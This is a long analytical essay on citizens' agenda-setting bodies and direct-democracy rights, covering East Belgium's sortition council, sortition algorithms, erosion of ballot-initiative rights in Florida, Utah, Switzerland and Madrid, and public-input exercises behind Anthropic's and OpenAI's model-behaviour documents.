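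These counts probably overstate what the assemblies changed. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, who have followed the project from the start, published a review in January 2025. *The Ostbelgien Model* reports that many early recommendations asked for things that already existed to some degree, or were too vague to turn into law. When the government acts, it is hard to tell whether the citizens persuaded it. For instance, the summary mentions that the government raised care-sector pay by about 12% on average, but a government short of nurses might have done so anyway. Velghe and colleagues are also not entirely detached, since their team includes Niessen and Reuchamps.

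The organizers responded by encouraging assembly members to explain the reasons for each proposal, so that politicians could act on the idea even if they could not use the wording. These explanations make a recommendation harder to dismiss on technical grounds, but also give politicians more freedom to decide what it meant. During the debate on immigration, the region's public broadcaster, BRF, quoted member of parliament José Grommes as saying that not every recommendation could be carried out as written and that the dialogue was not a wish list.

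Parliament's follow-up is thorough but slow. The sixth assembly submitted its recommendations in November 2024. The committee's record, *Ausschuss III* (Parlament der Deutschsprachigen Gemeinschaft), dates the third public meeting to February 2026 and the final vote to 30 March, sixteen months after the submission.

The decree requires the Council only to receive progress reports from the staff, but Velghe and colleagues found that it also arranges informal meetings with ministers, and that its representatives sit in on committee meetings to make sure politicians have understood what the citizens meant. An assembly disbands when its work is done, so without a standing council it would have nobody to do this.

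The follow-up is also why assemblies are now held less often. The decree first allowed up to three a year, but the staff and the Council could not keep track of several sets of recommendations at once. Parliament therefore reduced the number to five in each five-year term.

### Paris and Aachen

Mehr Demokratie counts 56 permanent or regularly repeated bodies worldwide that choose at least some of their members by lot. Most answer questions that others set, but a few help set the agenda.

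Paris has had a standing assembly of 100 residents drawn by lot since 2021. Its members can write a bill for the elected city council to vote on, and in July 2024 the council adopted one with measures against homelessness. A finished bill leaves politicians less room for interpretation than a recommendation does. But the people who help choose the problem also write the solution, and Bouricius would keep those two tasks separate.

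In the German city of Aachen, residents choose one topic a year from a prepared list in an online survey, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Permanent citizens' assembly in Aachen*. For the 2025 round, on transport, the city wrote to 3,500 people to fill 56 places. More people take part in choosing the topic than in East Belgium, but they can choose only from the list. As in the example of the building site, the person who prepares such a list may influence the result more than the voters do.

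Even a permanent body can stop meeting. Oregon law still provides for panels drawn by lot to review ballot measures, but the state has not held them regularly for years. The Japanese town of Toyoyama invited randomly selected residents every year from 2011 to 2022, and then the practice stalled. Madrid abolished its council drawn by lot after a change of government. East Belgium's Council is backed by a decree and has paid staff and a budget (€90,000 in 2019), but parliament's Bureau has to approve the budget.

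### How much chance is left in the draw

The organizers of these bodies invite people at random and then choose among those who volunteer so that the group meets quotas for characteristics such as age, gender, education and place of residence. None of the bodies is therefore a simple random sample of the public.

Suppose 100 people volunteer for a council of 20. Eighty of them have a university degree and twenty do not, and the quota requires ten members from each group. Each volunteer without a degree has a one in two chance of a seat, and each graduate has a one in eight chance. The quota corrects for graduates volunteering more often, but it still leaves about 300 million billion possible councils, so the organizers need a way to pick one.

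The algorithms now in common use are designed to make volunteers' chances of being selected as equal as the quotas allow. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, point out that these algorithms draw from only a small number of possible panels, so two volunteers may always or never be chosen together. They propose giving every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being drawn.

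The organizers could simply draw 20 names, check the quotas, and start again if the group fails. In the example, about one draw in 1,800 would succeed. Real lotteries often have 20 to 30 quotas, which makes this method too slow. The new program instead goes through the volunteers in turn, counts how many valid panels each choice would leave open, and uses the counts to weight the choices. It still checks some of the quotas by drawing again if a panel fails them. It worked for 78 of 86 real lotteries, and the eight failures all involved an unusually large number of characteristics.

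More randomness makes the draw harder to manipulate. Under Leximin, a widely used algorithm, volunteers who lie about their characteristics can in theory raise their chances of selection close to certainty as the pool of volunteers grows. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, under certain assumptions, their method keeps the advantage from lying as small as possible. A less predictable draw also makes it harder to bribe members in advance.

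This makes volunteers' chances somewhat less equal. In a comparison of 47 lotteries, the volunteer least likely to be selected had a 3.4% chance on average, compared with 8% under Leximin. Under every method tested, at least half of the lotteries had a volunteer who was practically certain of a seat, usually because few others could fill a particular quota.

An algorithm can choose only from people who volunteered, and can balance only the characteristics that the organizers included. If people who distrust the government throw away the invitation, a council can match the population in age, gender and education and still contain hardly anyone who shares their view.

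### Who briefs the members

A lottery can stop parties and donors from choosing the members of a council, but the members still depend on other people for information. Bagg (2024), in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, considers this the main weakness of proposals to let citizens chosen by lot make laws. Lawmaking can cover any subject, and a decision in one area affects the money and attention available for others. Newcomers would need years to form independent views on all of it. Until then they would rely on the staff who explain the issues, suggest priorities and choose the experts, and powerful interests would focus on influencing those staff.

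Bagg still thinks lotteries are valuable, because ordinary people have no political career that a company or party could help or harm. He would use them for narrow checks. A *citizen oversight jury* would meet for a few days or weeks to answer a single question, such as whether officials who approved a merger had favoured a private interest over the public. Each side would present its own case, so the jurors would not depend on a supposedly neutral briefing. Service would be compulsory, so the jury would not consist of enthusiasts.

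Owen and Smith reach a similar conclusion from history. They were responding to John Gastil and Erik Olin Wright's proposal for a legislative chamber drawn by lot, whose members would serve for five years, or for two years with an option to renew. Athens and modern citizens' assemblies protected their members through short terms and limited tasks, and this chamber would have neither. Long-serving members with important committee posts would attract lobbyists just as elected politicians do, but would have no party to watch over them.

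They also doubt that such a chamber could set its own agenda. Someone has to collect ideas, filter them and manage the resulting list. If staff do this, the members lose their independence, and if experienced members do it, the others are no longer their equals. If factions do it, the chamber starts to resemble an elected one. Members whose favourite issue loses may also have little energy for examining the issues that won. In 2018, Owen and Smith could find no example of a body chosen by lot that had set an agenda effectively.

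Owen and Smith propose instead a pool of about 6,000 citizens, replaced every one or two years. Groups of 150 to 300, each drawn from the pool for a single issue, would examine proposals from elsewhere, such as an elected chamber or popular initiatives. Owen and Smith do not rule out a separate agenda assembly, but would test it first where the risks are low.

The two remedies conflict. Rapid rotation gives lobbyists less time to cultivate members, but Bagg warns that short terms make members of a legislature more dependent on whoever briefs them. The East Belgian Council is a compromise, since its members have already served in an assembly and leave in stages. Members who have seen how staff choose experts and word questions are harder to steer than newcomers.

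Defenders of agenda councils reply that both criticisms apply mostly to bodies that can make laws. Kapelner argues in *Reviving the Boule* that a council which only chooses topics avoids the objection that citizens drawn by lot would displace elected representatives, because the legislature still makes the decisions. He contrasts this with current practice, in which policymakers, lobbyists and interest groups set the agenda informally and leave out most ordinary people.

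This answers the worry about legitimacy well, but the worry about staff less well. An agenda council has a narrower task than a legislature, but the question of which problems matter most is still very open-ended. Bouricius tries to address this with his Oversight Council, which could probably hire and fire the other bodies' staff and would rule on complaints about biased presentations, but that council would need its own staff. Bouricius also observes that most elected legislators never read the bulk of the bills they vote on, so a fair comparison must also count their dependence on advisers and party colleagues.

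Bagg concedes that a council drawn by lot might weaken the control of donors and parties over the agenda if it judged a series of specific items put forward by outside groups. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy*, a 2025 proposal, would use large temporary juries to choose among agenda items suggested by elected legislators. A critic objected that the legislators could keep out whatever they disliked. The author replied that a single legislator could put an item before the jury. That helps with topics on which politicians compete for votes, but not with those they would all rather avoid, such as their own pay.

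### Who framed the topics in East Belgium

East Belgium now offers the kind of low-risk test that Owen and Smith asked for. Its Council has worked more like Bagg's compromise than like Bouricius's Agenda Council. It has no research staff to search for neglected problems. It mostly sorts through suggestions from others, which limits how far anyone can mislead it.

Politicians and experts designed the arrangement without citizens, a paradox that Niessen and Reuchamps acknowledge. The parties also appointed six members of the first Council, a quarter of the total. These six could not have imposed a topic on their own, but they could have blocked one at a meeting with the minimum attendance.

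The role of the staff is harder to judge. Under the decree, the Council appoints the moderators, suggests experts and sets up an advisory committee to prepare the information for each assembly. Carnegie UK, however, says that the permanent secretary provides the information, invites the experts and selects the moderator. The secretary is an employee of the parliament, appointed by its most senior official, although the Council supervises the work. If Carnegie UK is right, much of the discretion that worries Bagg lies with one official of the institution that receives the recommendations. Neither account gives an example of a secretary who biased an assembly.

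Residents have used their formal rights less than the designers expected. Groups of 100 rarely formed to support a topic, even though that is only about one resident in 770. Parliament has since dropped the 100-person requirement, so the Council can now consider a suggestion from anyone. BRF's *Bürgerrat Ostbelgien sucht neue Themen für Bürgerversammlung 2027* reports that the Council is collecting topics for the autumn 2027 assembly, and that all residents can submit topics and vote on them until 18 December.

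When parliament amended the decree after five years, it also gave itself a larger part in choosing the topics. At least one topic must now come from the Bureau. BRF reports that the Council may choose among three such proposals, and that all the party groups agreed to the amendments. Parliament wanted advice on matters it was about to decide anyway, which makes the advice more likely to have an effect. But for those topics, citizens choose from a list that politicians wrote. Velghe and colleagues see possible benefits in the change and recommend watching how much control parliament gains over the agenda.

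Residents, parties and officials could all have suggested care, housing and old age, so the topics alone do not show who had the most influence. In 2019 the organizers published the residents' suggestions and let people vote on them, so a researcher could check how often the Council follows the most popular ideas and how often it prefers those of the parties or the government. Neither Niessen and Reuchamps nor Velghe and colleagues report such a comparison.

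## When governments grant, weaken or abolish citizens' agenda rights

East Belgium's parliament was able to give itself a larger role in choosing topics because it had created the Citizens' Council by decree and could amend that decree. Many agenda rights are vulnerable in the same way, because officeholders grant them and later officeholders may want to take them back.

### Why anyone in power gives them away

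A majority that introduces the popular initiative gives up some control over the agenda, but it may still gain if it expects to lose office. *Direct Democracy Backsliding, 1955-2022* (Matsusaka 2024) models a ruling party that decides how costly an initiative will be before it knows who will win the next election or what the median voter will want. The winner of the election then chooses a policy, and voters can override it if they pay the cost. A government that disagrees with the voters will concede just enough that an initiative isn't worth its cost to them, so a higher cost lets the government concede less.

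Let p be the party's chance of keeping power and q the chance that the median voter will agree with it. A higher cost helps the party if it is in power and the voters are against it, which has probability p(1 − q). It hurts the party if it is out of power and the voters are on its side, which has probability (1 − p)q. The net effect is

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q.

A party with an 80% chance of keeping power and a 50% chance of agreeing with the voters therefore gains by making initiatives harder. If its chance of keeping power falls to 30%, it gains by making them easier.

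The history of the Swiss cantons suggests that splits within ruling majorities are another reason. Leemann (2014), in *Direct Democracy*, coded every cantonal constitution and amendment since 1803. Fewer than a third of the cantons, with less than a tenth of the population, had citizens' assemblies in 1803. Most of the others acquired their rights through later political conflicts, contrary to the popular belief that direct democracy grew out of ancient custom.

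Leemann argues that a new issue can divide a ruling party without making it worthwhile for the losing faction to leave. The faction can instead join the opposition in creating a referendum or an initiative, which lets it contest that issue separately. In Aargau in 1841, the main conflict was religious, and the liberals and radicals together refused the Catholics' demand for a popular veto over laws. After the hunger crisis of 1845 and 1846, the radicals and liberals split over economic questions. In the constitutional revision that began in 1849, the radicals sided with the Catholics, and the canton gained a referendum on laws and a right to recall the legislature.

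To test this more widely, Leemann scored 25 cantons from 1848 to 1995 on how many such rights their citizens had and how easily they could use them. He used the number of parties each canton sent to the national lower house as a rough measure of its political divisions. In the simplest comparison, each additional party was associated with a score 0.34 points higher, on an index built from six-point ratings. When he compared each canton with itself over time and allowed for national trends and child mortality, the figure fell to 0.10. For 1848 to 1895 alone, it was 0.07 and only weakly significant. The effect is small, and the rights may partly explain the number of parties, since an initiative helps small parties get attention.

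Popular pressure sometimes won citizens these rights. In St Gallen in 1831, 600 men with sticks marched on the constitutional convention, which then gave citizens a veto over laws. The veto was weak because citizens who did not vote counted as supporters of the law. Leemann considers the march an exception, since most cantons extended citizens' rights later by amending existing constitutions, without such a threat.

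### Who voted for the Swiss initiative

The national initiative needed the voters' approval as well as parliament's. Three Conservative members had asked for it in 1884, complaining that the ruling Radicals and Liberals drew electoral districts to their own advantage. The government opposed it, but enough members of its coalition defected for it to pass the lower chamber. On 5 July 1891, 60.3% of the voters approved it.

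Leemann, Emmenegger and Walter (2025), in *Vox Populi*, studied which places supported it. They used 22 earlier referendums in which parliament and the people had voted on the same text to place members of parliament and 1,859 municipalities on one scale from liberal to conservative. When a municipality voted against a law and the country rejected it, the municipality's voters had reason to think they were closer to the median voter than parliament was. Such places had the most to gain from a way to bypass parliament.

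Municipalities closer to the median voter supported the initiative more strongly, even in Radical strongholds. The result held when the researchers allowed for local traditions of direct democracy and for places with extreme views. When they also allowed for party strength, the estimated effect in the main table of *Vox Populi* fell by about a quarter. A typical difference in a municipality's position changed the yes vote half as much as a typical difference in its Conservative vote. These figures are averages for municipalities rather than records of individual votes, but the municipalities were small and residents of each usually voted alike, with a typical minority of only 17%.

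If poor representation creates demand for an initiative, better representation should reduce that demand. The 1884 motion named proportional representation as an alternative. Leemann and colleagues also cite later research on the cantons, which found that interest in more direct democracy often faded once proportional representation had corrected the worst imbalances.

### Raising the cost of qualifying

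Governments can leave a right in place but make it harder to use. Matsusaka collected every constitutional amendment on initiatives and referendums that legislatures in 26 American states put to their voters from 1955 to 2022. He also counted the amendments on this subject that citizens proposed through initiatives. The table leaves out proposals with a mixed or neutral effect.

| Who proposed the amendment | Would make direct democracy harder | Voters approved | Would make it easier | Voters approved |
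|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | 73 | 60% | 17 | 82% |
| Citizens | 9 | 6 of 9 | 20 | 6 of 20 |

Higher signature requirements were the most common restriction. Matsusaka found that citizens' agenda rights eroded steadily over seven decades, without a recent surge in restrictions. Republican legislatures proposed 46 of the 73 restrictions, and Democratic and divided legislatures largely stopped proposing them after 2000.

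Matsusaka's model of self-interest did not explain the pattern well. Restrictions were no more common where a ruling party was out of step with its voters, and the party's prospects of losing power made little difference. Republican control remained the strongest predictor even when he allowed for how each state's voters leaned. He suggests that some legislators object to citizens making laws, and quotes Paul LePage, then the Republican governor of Maine: "Referendum is pure democracy, and it has not worked for 15,000 years."

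Sometimes the motive is more immediate. In 2023 Ohio's Republican legislature asked voters to raise the majority needed for constitutional amendments from 50% to 60%, a few months before a vote on abortion rights. The state's top elections official said the plan was "100% about" keeping the abortion amendment out of the constitution. In August, 57% of voters rejected the change. The same year, after businesses had used ballot measures against California's laws, Democrats there proposed halving the time for collecting initiative signatures, but they dropped that part of the bill.

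Ohio's voters could protect their right because the change needed their consent. Ordinary laws need no such consent, and Matsusaka's figures leave them out. He considers them less important because the main rules are usually in the constitution, but Florida shows how much an ordinary law can do.

### Florida's petition law

Florida has had an initiative for constitutional amendments since 1968. An expert witness in a recent lawsuit traced it to a commission that worried about the Democrats' long control of the legislature, which had begun to act like a cartel. Citizens have since used the initiative to raise the minimum wage and allow medical marijuana over the objections of the Republicans who now dominate the legislature. In November 2024, measures on abortion and recreational marijuana won majorities but fell short of the required 60%. According to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, lawmakers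 responded by passing HB 1205.

In May 2025, Governor Ron DeSantis signed a Florida law that cut the time for handing in a signed petition from 30 days to 10, according to *Florida Decides Healthcare v. Byrd* by the League of Women Voters, one of the groups that sued over the law. Only citizens who live in Florida and don't have certain criminal records may now collect signatures. Anyone who holds more than 25 signed petitions must register with the state. Signers must give a driver's license number, a state identity number or part of their social security number.

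The US District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Final Order on Merits* (2026) describes the effects. The estimated fee for checking one statewide initiative's signatures rose from $1.131 million to $4.381 million. A campaign for clean water stopped collecting signatures. A campaign to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, lost the firm that ran its paid collectors and switched to mailing forms on request.

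Some of the rules also conflict. If more than 25% of a batch of petitions are invalid, state investigators must look into the campaign. An election official testified that at least a third are routinely invalid. Campaigns can lower that share by checking petitions before handing them in, but then they risk fines for missing the ten-day deadline.

Bloomberg Law's *New Florida Ballot Measure Requirements Blocked by Judge* (2025) reported in July that the judge, Mark Walker, had blocked the residence and citizenship rules. A federal appeals court panel suspended his order. After a trial, Walker upheld all the provisions he could review, but wrote that he would have struck down the bans on non-residents and non-citizens if the panel had not rejected his reasoning. He also accepted that the state had shown real examples of petition fraud.

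Walker could not review every claim, because a group must show a present or imminent injury to challenge a rule's future enforcement. Two of the three campaigns had stopped collecting signatures and said that their plans for 2028 depended on the case. Walker ruled that this made most of their injuries hypothetical. A restriction that leads campaigns to stop can therefore also reduce the number of groups entitled to challenge it.

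Walker concluded that Florida's initiative was "virtually dead" except for controversial issues that can attract tens of millions of dollars. But he thought the objections to the law concerned policy, which a court could not correct. The challengers appealed on 1 June 2026, according to Democracy Docket. By contrast, a federal judge in Arkansas threw out several similar rules, as ABC News' *Challengers score victories in lawsuit against Arkansas' restrictions on citizen ballot initiatives* (2026) reported in July.

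### Diluting a result: Switzerland's immigration vote

On 9 February 2014, Swiss voters accepted the initiative against mass immigration with 50.3% of the vote, a lead of fewer than 20,000 votes. The new constitutional article required annual limits on immigration and preference for Swiss citizens in hiring. It gave the government three years to renegotiate any treaty that conflicted with it.

The main obstacle was Switzerland's agreement with the European Union on the free movement of people. The EU refused to accept quotas, and ending that agreement would have ended six others linked to it. In December 2016, parliament passed a law without quotas. Employers must report vacancies in occupations with high unemployment to job centres, which gives registered job seekers a head start of five working days. These job seekers include EU citizens already living in Switzerland, so the law does not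 give preference to Swiss citizens either.

The Swiss People's Party, which had launched the initiative, said the law breached the constitution, but no Swiss court could strike it down. Opponents could have forced a referendum, though defeating the law would not have produced quotas. The party chose not to seek one, and a small private campaign failed to collect enough signatures.

The party instead launched a new initiative to end free movement, and 61.7% of voters rejected it in September 2020. Parliament's defenders can cite this as evidence that it had judged the public's priorities correctly. The 2014 text had no provision for what should happen if the EU refused to negotiate, so voters had never chosen between quotas and the treaties. But parliament made that choice for them in 2016, when nobody could be sure they would agree.

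### Reversing or ignoring a vote

Utah's legislature went further and replaced a law voters had passed. In 2018, 50.3% of voters approved an initiative that created an independent commission to draw electoral districts and banned maps that unduly favoured a party. In 2020 the legislature repealed that law and reduced the commission to an advisory role. A year later, it ignored the commission's proposals and adopted its own map, which divided the Democratic area around Salt Lake City among four congressional districts.

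In July 2024, the Utah Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the legislature needs a compelling reason to undo or impair a government reform that citizens pass by initiative. The court based its ruling on the people's right, under the state constitution, to alter their government.

Within weeks, the legislature proposed a constitutional amendment to overturn the ruling. Legislative leaders wrote the ballot question, which described the amendment as a way to "strengthen the initiative process". The courts declared the amendment void before the election, partly because this wording was misleading. In August 2025, a judge restored the redistricting rules that voters had passed, and that November she chose a new congressional map for the 2026 elections. Three congressional elections had taken place between the repeal and these decisions.

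An executive can also refuse to act. In 2017, 59% of voters in Maine approved an expansion of Medicaid, but Governor LePage would not carry it out because the legislature had not funded it to his satisfaction. State courts ordered his administration to file the necessary plan. The expansion began only after a new governor took office in January 2019.

In Iceland, a vote was set aside legally. After the banking collapse of 2008, the country elected 25 people to prepare a new constitution. The Supreme Court annulled the election over procedural flaws, so parliament appointed nearly the same people to a council. In 2011 the council unanimously approved a draft that would have let 10% of voters force a referendum on a law or submit a bill, and 2% put a matter before parliament.

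In an advisory referendum in October 2012, about two thirds of those who answered the main question wanted the draft to be the basis of a new constitution. Turnout was 49%. Under the existing constitution, an amendment needed the approval of two successive parliaments with an election in between, so parliament, which would have lost agenda power under the draft, controlled whether the reform could proceed. The first parliament ended in spring 2013 without a final vote on the draft, and parties that opposed it won the election. Some lawyers had serious objections to the text, but the procedure also let parliament avoid giving a clear answer.

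### How often officials comply

Few studies have systematically examined how officials implement successful initiatives. *Stealing the Initiative* (2001), by Gerber, Lupia, McCubbins and Kiewiet, followed eleven in California and found that officials carried out some largely as written and others only in part or hardly at all. Eleven cases are too few to estimate reliably how often officials comply.

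Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, has covered more cases in less detail. It tracked about a hundred laws that voters made by initiative between 2010 and 2018. By early 2019, legislatures had amended or repealed more than a quarter of them. Some of these changes corrected mistakes or helped a law to work, so not all of them defied voters. The count also omits laws that officials left unchanged but failed to fund or enforce.

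### Madrid's short-lived council

Madrid had an online petition system and a council drawn by lot, and for a few months it combined them. The city opened its platform, Decide Madrid, in September 2015 under a new left-wing government. Any resident could post a proposal. To go to a citywide vote, a proposal at first needed support from 2% of residents aged 16 or over, but the city soon lowered this to 1%, or about 27,000 people.

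Only two of the more than 20,000 proposals that residents posted in the first few years reached even the lower threshold. One asked for a single ticket for all public transport, and the other for a set of environmental measures. Both won easily in February 2017, when about 8% of eligible residents voted. The city had promised to respect the results, but a regional authority ran the transport system, so the city could not introduce the ticket by itself.

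The *Observatorio de la Ciudad* (City Observatory) was meant to solve the problem of the threshold. Under rules that the elected city council adopted in January 2019, 49 residents drawn by lot would serve for a year, with time to study the proposals that had the most support on the platform. They could recommend a citywide vote on a proposal even if it had not reached the 1% threshold.

This design would have answered two common complaints. People who could not recruit 27,000 supporters would have had another route to a vote, and the members drawn by lot would not have had to think up an agenda or rely on staff to suggest one. But the members would have inherited the platform's bias toward already popular proposals, and they depended on the elected council to call the vote.

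The Observatory first met at the end of March 2019. The left lost its majority in May, and a coalition led by the conservative People's Party took over the city in June. In 2020 the new majority changed the rules and removed the residents drawn by lot. It kept Decide Madrid, which by then had several hundred thousand registered users and also handled part of the city's budget. The Observatory did not last long enough to show whether its design worked.

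### What protected the rights that survived

Switzerland's initiative is in the constitution, so parliament cannot abolish it without a referendum. Madrid's council was based on a regulation that a simple majority of the city's elected councillors could change. But constitutional status protects a right better against abolition than against rising costs. Florida's initiative is also in the state constitution, yet the legislature made it far more expensive to use without a constitutional amendment.

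Independent courts were decisive in protecting initiatives in Utah, though in Florida they mostly upheld the restrictions. In Mississippi, the state supreme court ended the right altogether in 2021. The state constitution allowed no more than a fifth of the signatures to come from any one congressional district, and the court ruled that nobody could meet this requirement now that the state had lost one of its five districts after the 2000 census. Legislators could not agree on a replacement in the sessions that followed. Switzerland's initiative has survived without courts that can overrule parliament, probably because citizens can challenge most new laws in a referendum.

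Organized users may do as much as legal protection to keep agenda rights in place. Swiss parties of the left and right, trade unions and campaign groups all launch initiatives, so a government that tried to abolish initiatives would face opposition from nearly every side. In Ohio, a campaign with money and volunteers could defend the existing rules at the polls. Madrid's council, by contrast, had 49 members, all temporary, and almost nobody outside it had yet gained anything from its work.

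These comparisons cannot give a failure rate, because most of the cases were included because somebody weakened or abolished a right. Matsusaka's series is less selective. Voters in his 26 states approved 44 restrictions in 68 years, or roughly one per state every 40 years, though this omits ordinary laws like Florida's. It is also hard to tell whether long use protects a right. A right that has lasted for a century has had time to gain defenders, but it may have lasted because it rarely threatened anyone who could have abolished it.

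## Public input at AI companies: who chose the questions and the options

Madrid's new majority had to amend a public regulation to remove the residents drawn by lot from the city's Observatory, but an AI company that asks people how its models should behave can stop asking without having to amend one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all asked people for this kind of input since 2023, while their own staff continued to write the rules.

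### Who writes the rules now

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, each publish a long document on how their models should behave. Both documents affect which requests a model refuses and how it handles disputed opinions, though neither determines which moral outlooks may compete for influence over the long-term future. They therefore show who does the writing when a company puts values into a document.

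*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and it takes precedence over any instruction or guideline that conflicts with it. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of its 84 pages. Dozens of other employees contributed or commented, and several Claude models gave feedback and drafted some passages.

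Sixteen named outsiders also commented in detail, including legal scholars, philosophers and AI researchers. The only two listed with a religious title are a Catholic priest and a Catholic bishop. Scientific American's *Should religious thinkers help shape AI?* reports that Anthropic has consulted theologians and ethicists as it refines Claude's behaviour. Everyone else can read the text and criticize it. Anthropic writes in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that it hopes "an external community can arise to critique documents like this".

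OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Outsiders can send comments through feedback forms or publish their criticism, and the company credits public feedback with many of the changes since the first version. Users and developers can change the rules that are defaults, but only OpenAI can alter the hard limits, which are mostly prohibitions.

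Some critics want firmer limits on how a company may revise its AI constitution. *Open problems with Claude's constitution* asks Anthropic to promise to at least consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to say publicly if it overrides either. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, recommend tying the document's undefined ethical terms to human rights law. That would bring the document closer to the Venice Commission's admissibility test, which relies on law that the body applying the test cannot rewrite.

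### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organization, asked 1,002 US adults to choose rules for a chatbot. The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. The organizers left out people who had not recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because earlier trials without this filter had produced unusable answers.

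At the time, Claude's constitution was a list of 58 short principles, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." During training, a model used these principles to compare possible answers, and the training rewarded the kind of answer it chose. Researchers could therefore use a different list without changing the rest of the training. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they made a list from the public's suggestions.

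Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online tool for mapping opinions. Polis shows people short statements from other participants and lets them vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit their own statements for others to vote on. The software groups people who tend to vote alike. To cut down on duplicates and nonsense, the researchers required each person to vote on 30 statements before adding one.

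The researchers wrote the instructions and 21 opening statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants could add any statements they liked, but most of these were not kept.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Statements submitted | 1,127 |
| Statements left after moderation | 275 |
| Distinct ideas kept after the test of agreement | 95 |
| Principles after merging and rewording | 75 |

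Moderators removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model couldn't report anything. That was reasonable in 2023, but AI agents can now send messages and use other software, so the choice the moderators removed has become a practical one.

The researchers kept 95 of the public's ideas to match the number they had counted in Anthropic's own constitution, because they worried that a list of a different length might disrupt the training. Three people then merged similar statements by hand and reworded the results as instructions, trying to change as little as possible.

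Huang and colleagues think their 21 opening statements are unlikely to have made a material difference. There is some reason to doubt this, because at least nine of them appear in the final constitution, either in nearly the same words or as part of a merged principle. But participants might well have suggested some of the nine anyway, such as the rules against racism, torture and threats.

### What the public list changed

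The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The two models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

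Individual answers suggest that the principles had some effect. The public model explained why the moon landing was not faked when asked about it, while the other model declined to give a view. The public model also refused to write a very scary story about death, apparently because participants had endorsed the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". They had voted on the principles without seeing examples of what each might do.

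These examples do not measure how closely either model followed its list. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and test such constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model follows a specific principle in its constitution.

The result did not bind Anthropic. The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic kept using its own constitution for Claude. In 2024, however, it added a principle on respecting disability rights to Claude 3's constitution and credited this exercise as the source. A longer document replaced that list of principles in 2026.

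### What a test of wide agreement leaves out

Polis's software divided the participants into two groups, one of 708 people and one of 386. (These add up to more than the 1,002 in the sample, and the paper does not explain the difference.) Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

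Keeping 95 ideas meant a cut-off of 0.723. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Its score is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, so it fails, even though about 86% of all participants agree with it. If both groups agree at the same rate, a statement needs about 85% agreement in each to pass. Since the median score was 0.70, more than half of the moderated statements missed the cut-off.

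Either group could block what the other wanted, so the test was stricter than majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. This veto protects a group from rules it dislikes, as long as the software recognizes it as a group. It doesn't guarantee that any group's own values make the list. A statement that everyone in the smaller group supports still fails if fewer than 72% of the larger group agree.

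One of the statements that failed would have put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and another would have put individual liberty above collective welfare. The final list also has no recognizable version of the opening statements on free speech, democracy, historical injustice, marginalized communities or non-Western perspectives. Most of what remained, such as being honest, kind and fair, is hard to object to.

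These are the subjects on which moral and political outlooks differ most. Even with them left off the list, a model still has to answer when someone asks about free speech or the limits of individual liberty. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles to the model. The consensus filter therefore moved the hardest choices from the public exercise to the model's training.

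A proportional rule would not solve this on its own. Members of a religious minority may approve of honesty and kindness as much as everyone else, so a list of such principles can satisfy justified representation without including anything distinctive to their faith. The organizers would have to ask people which disputed values mattered most to them. Even then, a faith followed by one person in 500 would have only about two members in a sample of this size.

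### OpenAI's grants

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic input to AI. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. OpenAI suggested questions, such as how an AI system should present disputed views, but the winning teams designed their own procedures. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for now.

The teams let participants contribute in different ways. One grant supported generative social choice, the slate-drafting method described earlier. Another went to a project by Andrew Konya and colleagues, who worked with members of the American public to develop rules on medical advice, vaccine information and wars. The researchers chose the three topics, and participants answered in their own words and voted on one another's answers. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, turned the points of agreement into draft rules,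 which experts and the public then revised. In the end, 75% to 81% of participants supported the rules, including at least 70% of every demographic group the researchers checked.

So Konya's participants could supply much of the content and judge the finished text, but OpenAI had not committed to adopting it. In January 2024 the company set up a small team, called Collective Alignment, to build on the grants.

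### OpenAI's consultation of 2025

In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wanted to consider much broader public input. In August it published *Collective alignment* (2025), which reports the results of an exercise of about that size. Participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. All had to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

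OpenAI selected prompts on sensitive subjects and generated four possible answers to each. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and gave reasons. Participants could also write their own criteria for judging an answer, but they did not review the Model Spec itself.

OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. The company concedes that it had already trained the model on human preference data, which probably affected how the model applied the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec's rules, so the 80% figure may overstate public support for them.

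The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI looked for changes to the rules that would narrow these gaps, and tried two methods:

- A model studied the disagreements, proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'.
- A researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether people's written reasons supported them.

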